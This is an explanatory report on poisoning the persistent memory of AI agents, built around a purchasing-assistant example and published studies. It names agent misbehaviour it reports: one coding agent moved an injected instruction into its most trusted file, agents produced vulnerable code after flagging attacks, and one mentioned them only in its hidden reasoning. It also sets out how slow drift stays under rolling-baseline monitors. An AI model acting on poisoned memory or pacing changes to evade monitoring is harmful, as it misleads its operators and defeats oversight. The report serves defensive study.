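# Poisoned Agent Memory: How Far Back It Can Be Trusted and Why a Known-Clean State Is Needed

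## What agents remember, how false entries get in, and what counts as known clean

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like read mail, query databases, edit files and place orders. The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents persistent memory, which is anything an agent saves in one session and reads back in a later one. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into that memory so that the agent later relies on it. Agents build much of their memory from web pages, documents and emails that strangers wrote, and current systems seldom keep a dependable record of where each entry came from (its provenance). So when someone discovers a poisoned entry, it is hard for the agent's owner to tell how far back the problem goes and whether any earlier copy of the memory can be trusted.

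Suppose a company runs a purchasing assistant that compares quotes, places routine orders and keeps notes on suppliers, adding about 40 entries a day. On day 31, it reads a supplier's document and saves, along with that day's ordinary notes, a false note that this supplier's quotes don't need to be compared with anyone else's. Nobody notices the false note until day 75.

### The forms of memory and the cycle that maintains them

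The simplest form of agent memory is a text file. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, load a file of standing instructions (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) at the start of every session. That file may point to further notes, which the agent opens only if it judges them relevant. Other agents keep a searchable database. Mem0, an open-source memory system, uses a language model to extract facts from each session and stores them, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations, and A-MEM keeps notes and links them to one another. Agents also condense a conversation when it nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and may save the summary. Some agents also store past solutions, either as records of how earlier tasks went or as reusable procedures, often called skills, for tasks of the same kind. *From Untrusted Input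 to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) singles out procedures as the higher-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does, while a false fact only informs its reasoning.

Whatever the form, the memory goes through the same cycle of retrieving, working and writing. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put it in two lines of notation. Before session *t*, the system retrieves some context *c* for the user's request *x* from the memory *M* that the previous session left behind:

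*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

After the session, it updates the memory with the full record of what happened, τ, including everything the tools returned:

*M*ₜ = U(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

ρ stands for whatever search method the system uses, and U for whatever it does when it writes, such as extracting facts, merging duplicates, rewriting old notes and drawing links. In the second line, each state of the memory is an input to the next, so a false entry feeds into every later state, and U may reword it. By day 75 the purchasing assistant's false note may survive only as half a clause in a summary of "supplier preferences".

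### Why this is a different problem from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the older attack, someone places an instruction in a web page or email, and the agent reads it during a task and mistakes it for a legitimate order. The attacker's text must be in the model's context each time for the attack to work, and its effect normally ends with the session. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write to the agent's memory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates where a user prefers to have invoices forwarded. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the false preference and apply it to all future invoices, long after the email has left its context.

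*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares the pair to two old attacks on websites, reflected and stored cross-site scripting. In a reflected attack the malicious code travels with a single request, while in a stored attack it sits in the site's data and runs for every visitor who loads the page.

The gap between planting and effect also spoils an obvious kind of test, the kind in which an evaluator examines each step as it happens. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers behind a study of 2,614 simulated attack runs reports that attacks with a delayed trigger, and attacks that drift slowly, could pass step-by-step evaluation until their effects appeared in later interactions. The second sort is slow poisoning: many small changes, each of which looks ordinary. (It has a further effect,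 on the baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which monitoring compares new behaviour.)

### Four ways in

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, around a fairly weak attacker. This outsider cannot touch the memory, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the user's messages, and can only leave content where the agent will read it. The attacker therefore has to get the agent to write the false entry into memory, and Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which that happens.

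| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that directs the agent to remember something | The text itself, which the agent stores as it stands |
| Standing policy | Any incoming content, weighed against a rule in the system prompt such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement of what satisfies the rule |
| Compaction | A full context window, or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's sense of what matters |
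| Experience to procedure | A completed task, a recovered error, a correction from the user | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

Only the explicit-instruction channel requires text that tells the agent to save something. The purchasing assistant's false note could have come through the standing policy, because such an assistant is told to save information about how to handle a supplier's quotes.

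Dash and colleagues ran the benchmark's 3,240 attack cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the harmful content reached memory and, when it did, how often it influenced the agent in a separate follow-up session. These rates averaged 34.25% and 17.40% on OpenClaw, and 66.67% and 64.70% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products suggests that both steps succeed in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES.

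The two agents run the same model, and the large gap between them comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more readily and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. For plausible false facts with no instruction attached, the write rate was 8.33% on OpenClaw and 64.50% on HERMES.

The filters that companies already run against prompt injection catch only some memory-poisoning attacks. Of the four defences that Dash and colleagues tried, the best was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard. It detected 67.67% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. But it detected 84.44% of the attacks with visible markers, such as commands to remember something, and only 42.50% of those that read like legitimate content. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning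 helped little. PIGuard, a smaller classifier, went from 38.33% to 47.67% overall after retraining, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. Filters probably miss attacks that look legitimate because a false statement in the style of an ordinary company policy can only be recognised by comparing it with the real policy.

The exact rates may not apply to other systems. The study used a single model, and in the email, Slack and web tasks the agent received the hostile content in a block labelled as external data instead of fetching it through a tool, as a real agent would.

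### How often the attacks work now

The best-known early result is MINJA, an attack presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that needed only ordinary queries to the agent. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives its reported success rates as above 95% for getting a record into memory and above 70% for the attack as a whole, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. A January 2026 paper on agents for health records objected that MINJA's test conditions were idealised and that nobody had properly studied how well such attacks work in realistic use. The models tested are also old now, so the figures are not suitable as a current risk estimate.

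MemoryDojo, from November 2026, provides more useful measurements. Yang and colleagues combined office, travel, banking and chat tasks into 155 sequences, the longest with 60 task sessions, and ran them with five memory systems. In each run they added one piece of poison to one tool result, normally in the first task session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary work. A run counted as "reached" if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

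| Memory system | Runs reached, plain poison | Runs reached, poison tuned to the memory system | Runs reached after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.70% | 70.97% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 24.73% | 30.11% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 16.67% | 50.54% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.52% | 39.78% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 38.71% | 66.67% | 45.16% |

The last column comes from a harder set of runs that mix all four kinds of work, so it is only loosely comparable with the other two. But for every system, the share of later tasks affected was lower when the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation than in the same mixed runs without that history. Old entries compete with the poison for retrieval, so an agent that has been running for months may be somewhat less affected.

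In those long-history runs, the poison affected at most 5.32% of later tasks (with Memora), but it reached 45.16% of Memora's runs at least once. The low per-task rate is therefore less reassuring than it first seems, and it also makes the attack hard to notice.

Graphiti stored some form of the plain poison in 98.39% of runs but retrieved it in only 33.43% of later sessions, so an agent can behave correctly for a long time with poison in its memory. The poison also spread to other entries. When the agent retrieved it and acted on it, the system saved the record of that session to memory and sometimes rewrote harmless entries to include the poison. With A-MEM and the tuned poison, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least some from entries written or altered after the original. Deleting the original entry does not remove the poison in these other entries.

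MemoryDojo does not cover slow poisoning, because each run had only one insertion. Yang and colleagues leave repeated insertions and tests of defences to future work.

### Memory files: hard to get into, easy to exploit

In a July 2026 study, Gadgil and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex seldom overwrite their own memory files in response to outside content. This appears to conflict with the results above, but much of the difference is probably due to how the memory is written. The systems in MemoryDojo write to memory after every session, whereas a file like CLAUDE.md changes only when a person or the agent edits it. The finding also deserves less weight than the rest of the paper, because it rests on preliminary attempts for which the paper reports no counts.

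They did carefully measure what happens once a harmful rule is already in the file, for instance because the user copied a configuration from a public forum. They planted three rules: one that exposed the user's private key, one that installed a software package with known vulnerabilities, and one that promoted a credit card. Averaged over the three, the attack succeeded in 63.3% of single-session trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.0% with Claude Opus 4.7, 23.3% with GPT-5.2 and 60.0% with GPT-5.5. These numbers are rough because each combination of model and rule had only ten trials, and results could differ widely between rules. Opus never exposed the key but installed the vulnerable package in nine of ten trials.

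For anyone who has to clean up afterwards, the more troubling result concerns the trials in which the attack failed. In tests that ran over three sessions, with a chance for the rule to act in the first and the last, Opus refused the key-exposing rule every time, and every time the rule was still in the file at the end. With the credit-card rule it often recognised an injection, said so, and asked the user whether to delete the lines; the rule survived in nine sequences out of ten. A later session on a weaker model would find it waiting. GPT-5.2 did something odder with the package rule. It never ran the installation, but in one case that the researchers describe it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. (In fairness, both GPT models usually deleted the key-exposing rule and wrote a safety rule in its place.)

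Developers also can't rely on an agent's warnings. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave coding agents malicious memory files on 36 programming tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, which they ran with two other models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning trace rather than in the final message the developer reads. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack still generated vulnerable code.

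### Outside the laboratory

The best-documented case in a shipping product is MemoryTrap, which researchers at Cisco found in Claude Code and reported to Anthropic. If a user let the agent install an untrusted repository's dependencies, attacker-controlled text could end up in the memory files of every project on the machine, and the change survived reboots. In the demonstration, the compromised agent recommended keeping a secret key in a source file shared by the whole team, and gave no warning. Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt, which removed the particular authority the attack had exploited. Anthropic also said that it regards the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, that scripts running under that account may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. That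 position is defensible for a vendor, but it leaves users to determine what is in the memory.

MemoryTrap was a demonstration, and Cisco reported no victims. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) treats MemoryTrap as a textbook instance of ASI06.

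Some real attempts to poison agent memory look more like advertising than espionage. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported on web links, mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that open a person's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. These were attempts whose success varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many memories changed. It classifies the technique as AML.T0080 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and specifically as AML.T0080.000, the sub-entry for agent memory.

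Others are plainly malicious. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign in which harmful skills on ClawHub, a registry of shared agent skills, poisoned agents' memory files to persist. Even so, in November 2026, O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that practitioners still saw memory poisoning mostly in researchers' demonstrations and did not think attackers were using it broadly. This is only partly reassuring, because poison can sit in a store for a long time without any visible effect, and an organisation that has never checked its agents' memory would also report no cases.

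### "Unchanged" and "clean"

Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that companies often mistake the permanence of AI memory for accuracy. An old entry may be an outdated rule or a successful manipulation that nobody has removed. Companies can easily make the same mistake with backups.

A snapshot is a saved copy of the memory at one moment, whether or not anyone has checked it. The purchasing assistant's owner takes one every night. With ordinary integrity tools, the owner can prove that nobody has changed the day 40 snapshot since it was saved. These tools don't detect the false note from day 31, because it was already in the memory when the snapshot was taken.

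A verified state, or known-clean state, is a snapshot that has passed a stated check of its contents and is stored where the agent cannot change it. No check is perfect, and a verified state that contains poison the check missed is called a false clean record.

The purchasing assistant's owner checks its memory on days 28 and 56. On day 28 the memory is clean and passes. On day 56 the false note has been there for 25 days, but the check misses it and the memory passes again. On day 75 someone in accounts asks why one supplier has been getting all the orders. The dwell time, from the note's entry to its discovery, is 44 days.

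The investigator does not know that yet, but can immediately mark out the suspect window, which runs from the last verified state to the discovery. Every entry from that period is under suspicion.

| Suspect window | Starts from | Length | Entries under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it first appears | Day 56, a false clean record | 19 days | 760 |
| As it should be | Day 28, the last state that was in fact clean | 47 days | 1,880 |

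Someone who trusts the day 56 check will review 760 entries without seeing the original note, because it is among the 1,120 that the shorter window leaves out. Entries derived from the note may well be among the 760. That can make matters worse, because the investigator may find a bad summary from day 60, delete it, and restore everything else from the day 56 copy, which puts the false note back into use.

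Day 28 is the right place to start only because the poison happened to arrive three days later. If the owner used the same check on both days, the check that missed the note on day 56 could also have missed something on day 28. The 47 days are provisional too, until somebody traces the false note back to the document the assistant read on day 31.

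## How slow poisoning changes what monitoring counts as normal

The owner of the purchasing assistant found the false note only because someone in accounts asked a question. Monitoring might have revealed it sooner. Many operators track measures such as how often an agent uses each tool or hands a task to a person, and compare each day's figures with a baseline. Slow poisoning undermines this comparison when the baseline comes from the agent's recent behaviour, because it shifts the baseline too.

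### Why operators let the baseline move

A frozen baseline stays fixed at one date until an operator deliberately changes it, while a rolling baseline updates continually from recent behaviour. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud, recommends a rolling baseline. It advises operators to first collect two to four weeks of data on measures such as tool selection, escalations to a person and task completion. It then suggests weekly windows for agents still under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

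An agent's normal work shifts as people use it more. A baseline frozen at deployment therefore "will eventually flag every day as anomalous", and people stop reading alerts that arrive every day.

A rolling baseline treats what the agent did last month as evidence of what it should do this month, and the guidance does not discuss what happens if someone is steering the agent. It even recommends dynamic baselines to catch drift that static thresholds miss. That is fair where the static threshold is loose. If errors normally run at 2% and the fixed alarm is at 20%, a narrow band around recent behaviour will catch much smaller changes. Whether it catches slow changes depends on how fast the behaviour changes compared with how fast the baseline adjusts.

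### The arithmetic of a slow drift

In a variant of the purchasing assistant example, the supplier's documents plant many small false notes over several months instead of one, each slightly favourable to the supplier. The supplier's share of orders is normally 20%, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the notes raise it by 0.2 points, or 0.05 standard deviations, a day. The monitor raises an alarm when a day's share is 3 standard deviations above the baseline. The calculation counts days from the start of the drift and at first ignores the daily noise.

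Let *x*ₜ be the figure on day *t*, in standard deviations above its starting level, so that *x*ₜ = 0.05*t*. The rolling baseline *b* takes in one tenth of each new day:

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1(*x*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁)

The monitor looks at the gap between today's figure and yesterday's baseline, *g*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁. Each day the update closes a tenth of the gap and the drift adds another 0.05:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*g*ₜ + 0.05

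The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, at 0.1*g* = 0.05, or *g* = 0.5. That is a sixth of the alarm level, so the alarm never goes off, however long the drift continues. With a steady drift of *d* a day, the gap settles at *d*/0.1, so this monitor misses every steady drift below 0.3 standard deviations (1.2 points) a day.

With a frozen baseline the gap is simply *x*ₜ, and 0.05*t* reaches 3 on day 60.

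A cumulative-sum test, a method from factory quality control, is faster because it adds up small excesses instead of waiting for a large one. Each day the operator takes the distance from the frozen baseline, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches 5. For the first ten days *x*ₜ is no more than 0.5, so the total stays at zero. Day 11 adds 0.05, day 12 adds 0.10, and so on. After *m* such days the total is 0.025*m*(*m* + 1), which is 4.55 for 13 days and 5.25 for 14, so the alarm goes off on day 24.

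| Day | Supplier's share of orders | Gap from rolling baseline (alarm at 3) | Gap from frozen baseline (alarm at 3) | Cumulative sum (alarm at 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.0% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 24 | 24.8% | 0.46 | 1.20 | 5.25, alarm |
| 60 | 32.0% | 0.50 | 3.00, alarm | 63.75 |
| 365 | 93.0% | 0.50 | 18.25 | over 3,000 |

After a year the supplier has nearly all the orders, and by the rolling baseline every single day has looked ordinary.

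The cumulative sum helps only if the operator measures from the frozen baseline. The gap from the rolling baseline never exceeds 0.5, so the allowance would cancel it and the total would stay at zero. Even with the frozen baseline, a drift that stops at 0.4 standard deviations sets off none of the three alarms. An effect that alternates daily between 1.0 and zero also sets off none of them, because the total loses on each quiet day what it gained the day before.

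Real figures are noisy, which changes when alarms occur. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from day to day, the frozen baseline will more likely than not have raised an alarm by about day 31, because random variation will push some day's figure past the threshold. The rolling baseline will also raise an alarm roughly once in 135 days once the gap has settled, compared with once in 580 days without drift. Each of these alarms will look like one odd day between normal ones, and an operator could easily dismiss it.

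The weekly and monthly windows in the guidance also miss slow drift. If the baseline is a plain average of the previous seven days, its data are four days old on average, and a steady drift has to reach 0.75 standard deviations a day to set off the alarm. With a 30-day average, the threshold falls to about 0.19 standard deviations a day, which is still almost four times as fast as the supplier's drift.

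### The boiling frog

Network security researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. A group at Berkeley examined detectors that learn what normal traffic on a large network looks like. These detectors use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns of variation in data, and the operator regularly retrains them on recent traffic. An attacker can add a little junk traffic before one retraining and somewhat more before the next, until the detector accepts a pattern that would once have set off an alarm. This became known as the boiling frog attack, after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water warms slowly. The group first described how to compromise these detectors in a 2008 technical report, and followed it with *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson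 and colleagues (2009) evaluated poisoning techniques against the same kind of detector and developed a defence.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out exactly how fast an attacker can move a simpler detector. It keeps an average of past data and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a radius *r* from that average. The attacker can add data but can't alter what is already there, which is also the position of an outsider who can only leave documents for an agent to read. The best attack is to place every new point at the very edge of the radius, in the direction the attacker wants to go. Let *D* be the distance the average has moved, in units of *r*, after *i* attack points. If the detector keeps all its data, starting with *n* points, then

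*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

If it keeps a fixed window of *n* points, and each update removes a point at the current average, then

*D* = *i*/*n*

The rolling baseline in the purchasing example follows the second formula, with *n* = 10 and *r* = 3. The attacker can move the average by at most *r*/*n* = 0.3 a day, the same limit as before. Moving it by five radii takes 50 points against this fixed window, and more than 1,470 against a detector that started with 10 points and discards nothing.

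A detector that keeps all past data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. In the purchasing example, the drift sets off an alarm only if the window is longer than 60 days. With a 100-day window, the alarm comes on day 92, about a month later than with a frozen baseline.

They also prove that if the attacker supplies only a fraction *ν* of the data, and the honest data stay centred where they started, the expected displacement never exceeds *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii, no matter how long the attack lasts. For an attacker with 10% of the data, the limit is 0.11 radii. This bound can fail for a purchasing assistant, even when the malicious supplier's documents are a small part of what it reads. The monitor's data are the agent's own actions, and a poisoned memory can change how the agent treats every supplier's quotes, which moves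 the supposedly honest data too.

Some detectors have resisted gradual poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag whatever they reproduce badly, on sensor data from a water-treatment testbed. Gradual poisoning failed to make the detectors accept high-magnitude attacks, and none were accepted until they were scaled down. For three of the scaled-down attacks, adding two related sensors to the model blocked the poisoning completely. The readings in a water plant constrain one another, because a tank can't fill without water flowing into it, so an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. An agent's figures are more loosely related, but if the assistant favours one supplier, the number of quotes it compares per order should fall, and the average price may rise. Monitoring such measures together is probably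 worthwhile, although this result from industrial sensors does not show how much it would help.

An alarm can also come too late. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of simulated control agents, a robot called Hopper fell within about 30 steps of the start of a moderate drift, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is a fragile test case, since it fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. Still, an alarm on day 24 is useful only when the harm builds up over a longer time. It helps against a supplier who gains 0.2 points a day, but much less if the agent can send one large payment on day 10.

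### Evidence from agents with memory

Surveys of agent security describe the same problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts drift in a separate class because it has no single payload for a defender to find. According to the survey, only monitoring the distribution of behaviour across hundreds of sessions can detect it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a cluster of slightly biased memories may shift an agent's behaviour long before any one of them would trigger a safety classifier. If monitoring has to run over hundreds of sessions, a baseline that updates every week or month will have absorbed much of the change by the end.

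In the best-known experiment on slow drift in agents, a computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 attacks. Homeland Security Newswire covered the study, and the Regina researcher described it in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. According to the article, they ran four kinds of multi-step attack (chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift) and tracked how the agent's behaviour developed as well as whether the attack succeeded.

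In some runs, the behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at a later one, before the attack took effect. This is a problem for cumulative-sum tests, because the total shrinks during a lull. It also means that a suspicious figure returning to normal doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

The researcher argues for testing that follows an agent across a whole sequence of interactions, and the results as described support that. They are weaker evidence of how common or effective slow drift is, because the article gives no success rate for any of the four kinds of attack and all of the runs were simulated.

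The other evidence is also limited. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and released code, data or prompts. These covered persistent and long-horizon threats less than attacks on prompts, reasoning, memory and tools, although Baek and colleagues caution that this describes their selection and not the whole field. MemoryDojo did not test slow poisoning. None of these works measures how many standard deviations a day a real campaign would move an agent's behaviour, so the 0.05 in the purchasing example is an assumption.

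### Honest change sets off the same alarms

Now suppose that nobody has poisoned the memory. The supplier has improved its delivery times, the assistant has noted this correctly, and the supplier's share of orders rises by the same 0.2 points a day. Every *x*ₜ is the same as before, so the cumulative-sum test again raises an alarm on day 24, the frozen baseline raises one on day 60, and the rolling baseline never does. No test on these figures can distinguish this case from poisoning. The difference is in the memory, where the favourable notes are based on real deliveries instead of the supplier's own documents.

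Agents also change without an attacker or a change in the business. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark they built, AgingBench. They planted facts in simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions, asked the agent about them at checkpoints, and scored the answers by rule against a key. In more than 400 runs across 10 memory systems and 6 models, accuracy generally declined as sessions accumulated, at a rate that depended on the memory system. They distinguish four kinds of ageing.

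| Kind of ageing | What happens | How it might look in the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing and rewriting drop details that matter later | "Compare three quotes for every order" shrinks to "prefers good value" |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | It applies one supplier's payment terms to another |
| Revision | A fact changes, and the agent uses the old version or miscalculates something derived from it | It counts on a discount that ended last year |
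| Maintenance | An event such as a change of model removes knowledge | It loses a spending limit after an upgrade |

An assistant that has lost its rule about comparing quotes through compression may behave exactly like one that has saved a false note saying comparison is unnecessary. The problem may not show in its replies either, since Zhu and colleagues found that an answer can be well formed even when the memory no longer contains the value in question. Routine maintenance can also cause a sudden change. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained a memory, the memory lost facts it had previously kept, though retrieval-based stores and stores managed by the agent itself were almost unaffected.

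AgingBench measures how well agents recall planted facts, so it doesn't show how often ageing would set off an alarm on tool use or order shares. It does suggest that drift alarms will often have innocent causes. That is dangerous because an operator who has found ten innocent causes in a row may reset the baseline after the next alarm without investigating.

Its method is useful to operators, though. The agent answers the same kinds of question at every checkpoint, and reads its memory without changing it. A company could run a fixed set of test tasks on a copy of the memory every week. Because the tasks stay the same, different results can't be due to a harmless change in workload. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested safety in a similar way, using a fixed set of test situations and varying how much history the agent had accumulated beforehand. Across eight memory designs in office-assistant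 scenarios, safety violations that came from memory became more frequent as the agent accumulated more history. Fixed tests show that the memory has changed the agent's behaviour, but somebody still has to find out which entries caused the change and where they came from.

### When the reviewer reads the same memory

A numerical baseline does not depend on the agent's notes, but the handling of its alarm may well. Suppose the alarm on day 24 goes to a second language model that reviews alerts, and this reviewer looks up the company's purchasing rules in the assistant's memory. It finds several poisoned notes that describe the supplier as preferred and accepts them as company policy that explains the rise in orders. It then closes the alert and resets the frozen baseline, so the higher level of orders now counts as normal.

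One false rule is enough to make an agent's changed behavior look normal, without slow poisoning, if the rule also changes the standard the reviewer uses to judge that behavior. In Semantic Norm Drift, for instance, agents come to follow an uploaded document that looks like official policy. A human reviewer can also be misled by asking the agent why it prefers a particular supplier, since the agent will answer from its poisoned notes.

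*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that writes its own rules into memory after observing real attacks. The paper shows that an attacker can use this normal learning to make the defence store a rule that still blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service.

How an operator sorts alerts also affects whether poisoning is caught. AWS recommends sending behaviour anomalies to a person, escalating security-relevant ones immediately, and sending performance anomalies to automated investigation. These defaults are sensible, but a poisoned purchasing assistant might first show up as a rise in average costs, which some companies would classify as a performance anomaly. If the automated investigation relies on the agent's memory, it may accept the poisoned notes as an explanation and close the alert. The reviewer, human or automated,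 should therefore take the rules from a source the agent can't write to, such as the signed purchasing policy, and treat the agent's notes as evidence to examine.

### Running both baselines, and resetting the frozen one

An operator should run both kinds of baseline, since each works where the other fails. The rolling baseline picks up sudden changes and stays usable as the agent's work develops. The frozen baseline, together with a cumulative-sum test, picks up the slow changes that the rolling one absorbs. The distance between the two also shows how far the rolling baseline has moved. On day 60 of the purchasing example, it is 2.5 standard deviations above the frozen one, even though the rolling monitor has raised no alerts.

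If the poison was already affecting the agent during the two to four weeks that the frozen baseline records, the baseline includes its effect. In the original version of the example, with the single false note from day 31, if the owner had built a baseline from the weeks after the day 56 check, it would have counted the favoured supplier's orders as normal. The operator should therefore collect the figures right after a verified state and store them where neither the agent nor its reviewer can change them.

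An operator has two good reasons to reset the baseline. The first is a planned change, such as a new model, a new tool or a new line of work. The operator should inspect the memory and run the fixed test tasks beforehand, because afterwards the effects of the change will be mixed with those of any poison. The second is an alarm that a person has traced to a legitimate cause by reading the entries behind the drift and checking them against outside records. The cause has to fit the drift's size and timing. A contract signed in March doesn't explain a rise that began in January. If the inspection finds neither poison nor a convincing cause, the baseline should stay where it is and the alert should stay open. If the baseline is old or produces many alerts, the operator should schedule an inspection. Resetting it without one would turn it into a slow rolling baseline.

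Inspecting the new entries after each alarm takes work. If legitimate change continued at 0.05 standard deviations a day and the operator reset the baseline after every alarm, the cumulative-sum test would go off about 15 times a year for this one measure. At 40 new entries a day, each inspection would cover about 960 entries. Raising the test's limit from 5 to 10 would save little work, because each alarm would come 30 days after a reset instead of 24.

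The operator should also keep every old frozen baseline. After each reset, the behaviour can move another 1.2 standard deviations before the next alarm. If inspections miss the poison five times in a row, the supplier's share will have risen from 20% to 44%, and every step will have a signed explanation. Comparing current behaviour with the oldest baseline at each reset would show the total change.

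## What can be detected when a memory is written or read

Monitoring an agent's behaviour catches poisoning only after it has begun to affect the agent's work. A detector can also check the memory itself when the agent writes an entry or reads one back. Four kinds of detector could have caught the purchasing assistant's false note: one that monitors file changes, one that reads the entry, one that tracks the agent's tool calls, and one that measures how the entry changes the agent's next action.

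### File changes

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on a user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. The operating system can record which file changed, the type of operation, the change in bytes and the time since the previous change. It does not record what the text means, so a true note about a supplier and a false one of the same length look identical in the record.

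Chen and colleagues ran a stripped-down version of OpenClaw, using the model Gemini 3 Flash, on four workloads: coding, research, operations (which often edits the agent's own settings) and general assistance. The agent worked through each workload's 30 tasks in five orders. The researchers then inserted attacks into the recorded file activity. Each of the 23 attack types combined a target (memory, instructions or settings), an operation (modify, add, delete or block access) and a size, from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer.

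For each file and operation, the detector learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of two quantities in normal work: the change in size, *s*, and the logarithm of the time since the last change, Δ*t*. It scores a new change by whichever is further from normal:

score = max( |*s* − μₛ| / σₛ , |log Δ*t* − μₜ| / σₜ )

A score of 2 or more sets off the alarm. The first version of the paper sorted the 23 types by their lowest detection rate in any workload. For 11 types, the rate was at least 80% in every workload. These included replacing or deleting a whole memory file, and changes to instruction files that the agent rarely edits. The lowest rate was between 50% and 80% for 8 types, and below 50% for the other 4, which were all small writes to memory.

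| Change to memory | Coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify about a line | 70% | 80% | 42% | 53% |
| Modify four bytes or fewer | 63% | 60% | 27% | 58% |
| Add about a line | 82% | 100% | 37% | 60% |
| Add four bytes or fewer | 65% | 58% | 48% | 23% |
| *Normal changes that set off a false alarm* | *36%* | *33%* | *8%* | *18%* |

The results in the coding and research columns look better than they are because those agents rarely changed their own files. The detector had only about 17 examples to learn from, so nearly any change looked unusual. In the operations workload, it had about 760 examples and raised far fewer false alarms, but the small attacks fell within the range of normal writing.

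The purchasing assistant, with its 40 entries a day, most resembles the operations agent. At these rates, the owner would get about three false alarms a day, and the false note would have a 37% chance of being flagged. Even if the owner knew that one of day 31's entries was false, on average only about one flagged entry in ten would be the false note.

A simpler rule raises an alarm at any change to a file. It caught every attack tested, but also flagged between 76% and 99% of normal changes. Chen and colleagues did not test slow poisoning, because each write in such an attack is designed to be ordinary.

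The revised version of the paper drops the three-way split and tests nine detectors on whole agent runs, 55 with an attack and 60 without. AIDE, a standard file-integrity tool, caught 52 of the 55 attacks. It also flagged 32 of the 60 normal runs, exactly those in which the agent had changed one of its own files. The detector with a separate model for each workload caught 20 of the 23 attacks it could score and flagged 7 normal runs.

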